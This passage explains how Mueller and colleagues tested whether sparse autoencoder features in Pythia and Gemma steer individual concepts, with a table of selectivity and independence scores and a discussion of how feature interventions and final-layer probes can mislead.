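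The features looked good under DCI with the added explicitness score. Most related to only one concept, and simple readouts could recover every concept almost perfectly. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a feature would affect only its own concept, if it had any effect.

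To test this, they took the feature most correlated with each concept and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in other concepts. Independence is the size of the same intended change divided by the sum of the changes that other concepts' features cause in the target concept. The table gives the averages when the correlation between the chosen concepts was 0.1.

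| Autoencoder | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. The sum seems to cover seven to nine values of the other concepts, so each side effect would average only about 40% to 50% of the intended one, which is still far from selective. Some individual features did much better than the averages.

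Mueller and colleagues also checked whether features interfered with one another by changing two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly (*R*² between 0.98 and 1), so the side effects came from the individual features and not from interactions between them. In encoder B, the effects of changing both codes also add exactly, but neither code controls one factor alone. Raising the first code by *d* implies an animal that is larger by *d*/√2 in a scene that is brighter by *d*/√2.

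However, B would also have a DCI score of 0, while these features scored well. A likely explanation is that a feature can be a good sign of a concept in the input without being what the model uses to express that concept in its output. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the features that detect a concept barely overlap with those that control it. The results from *RAVEL* are consistent with this, since directions found by a probe worked less well than directions trained on interventions with DAS. That comparison favours DAS, though, because its training closely resembles the test.

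Interventions can also mislead. Mueller and colleagues' selectivity test sets a feature to five times its highest value, which is far outside the model's normal range, so some of the side effects may be a reaction to the extreme value. Huang and colleagues avoid such values by copying each one from a real sentence, but the result may still be a state the model never reaches by itself, such as one that combines Tokyo's continent with everything else about Paris. Repeating the selectivity test with values from ordinary sentences would show how much of the effect remains. The test also measures its outcome with a probe on the final layer, and the probe's output may change even if the text the model writes does not.
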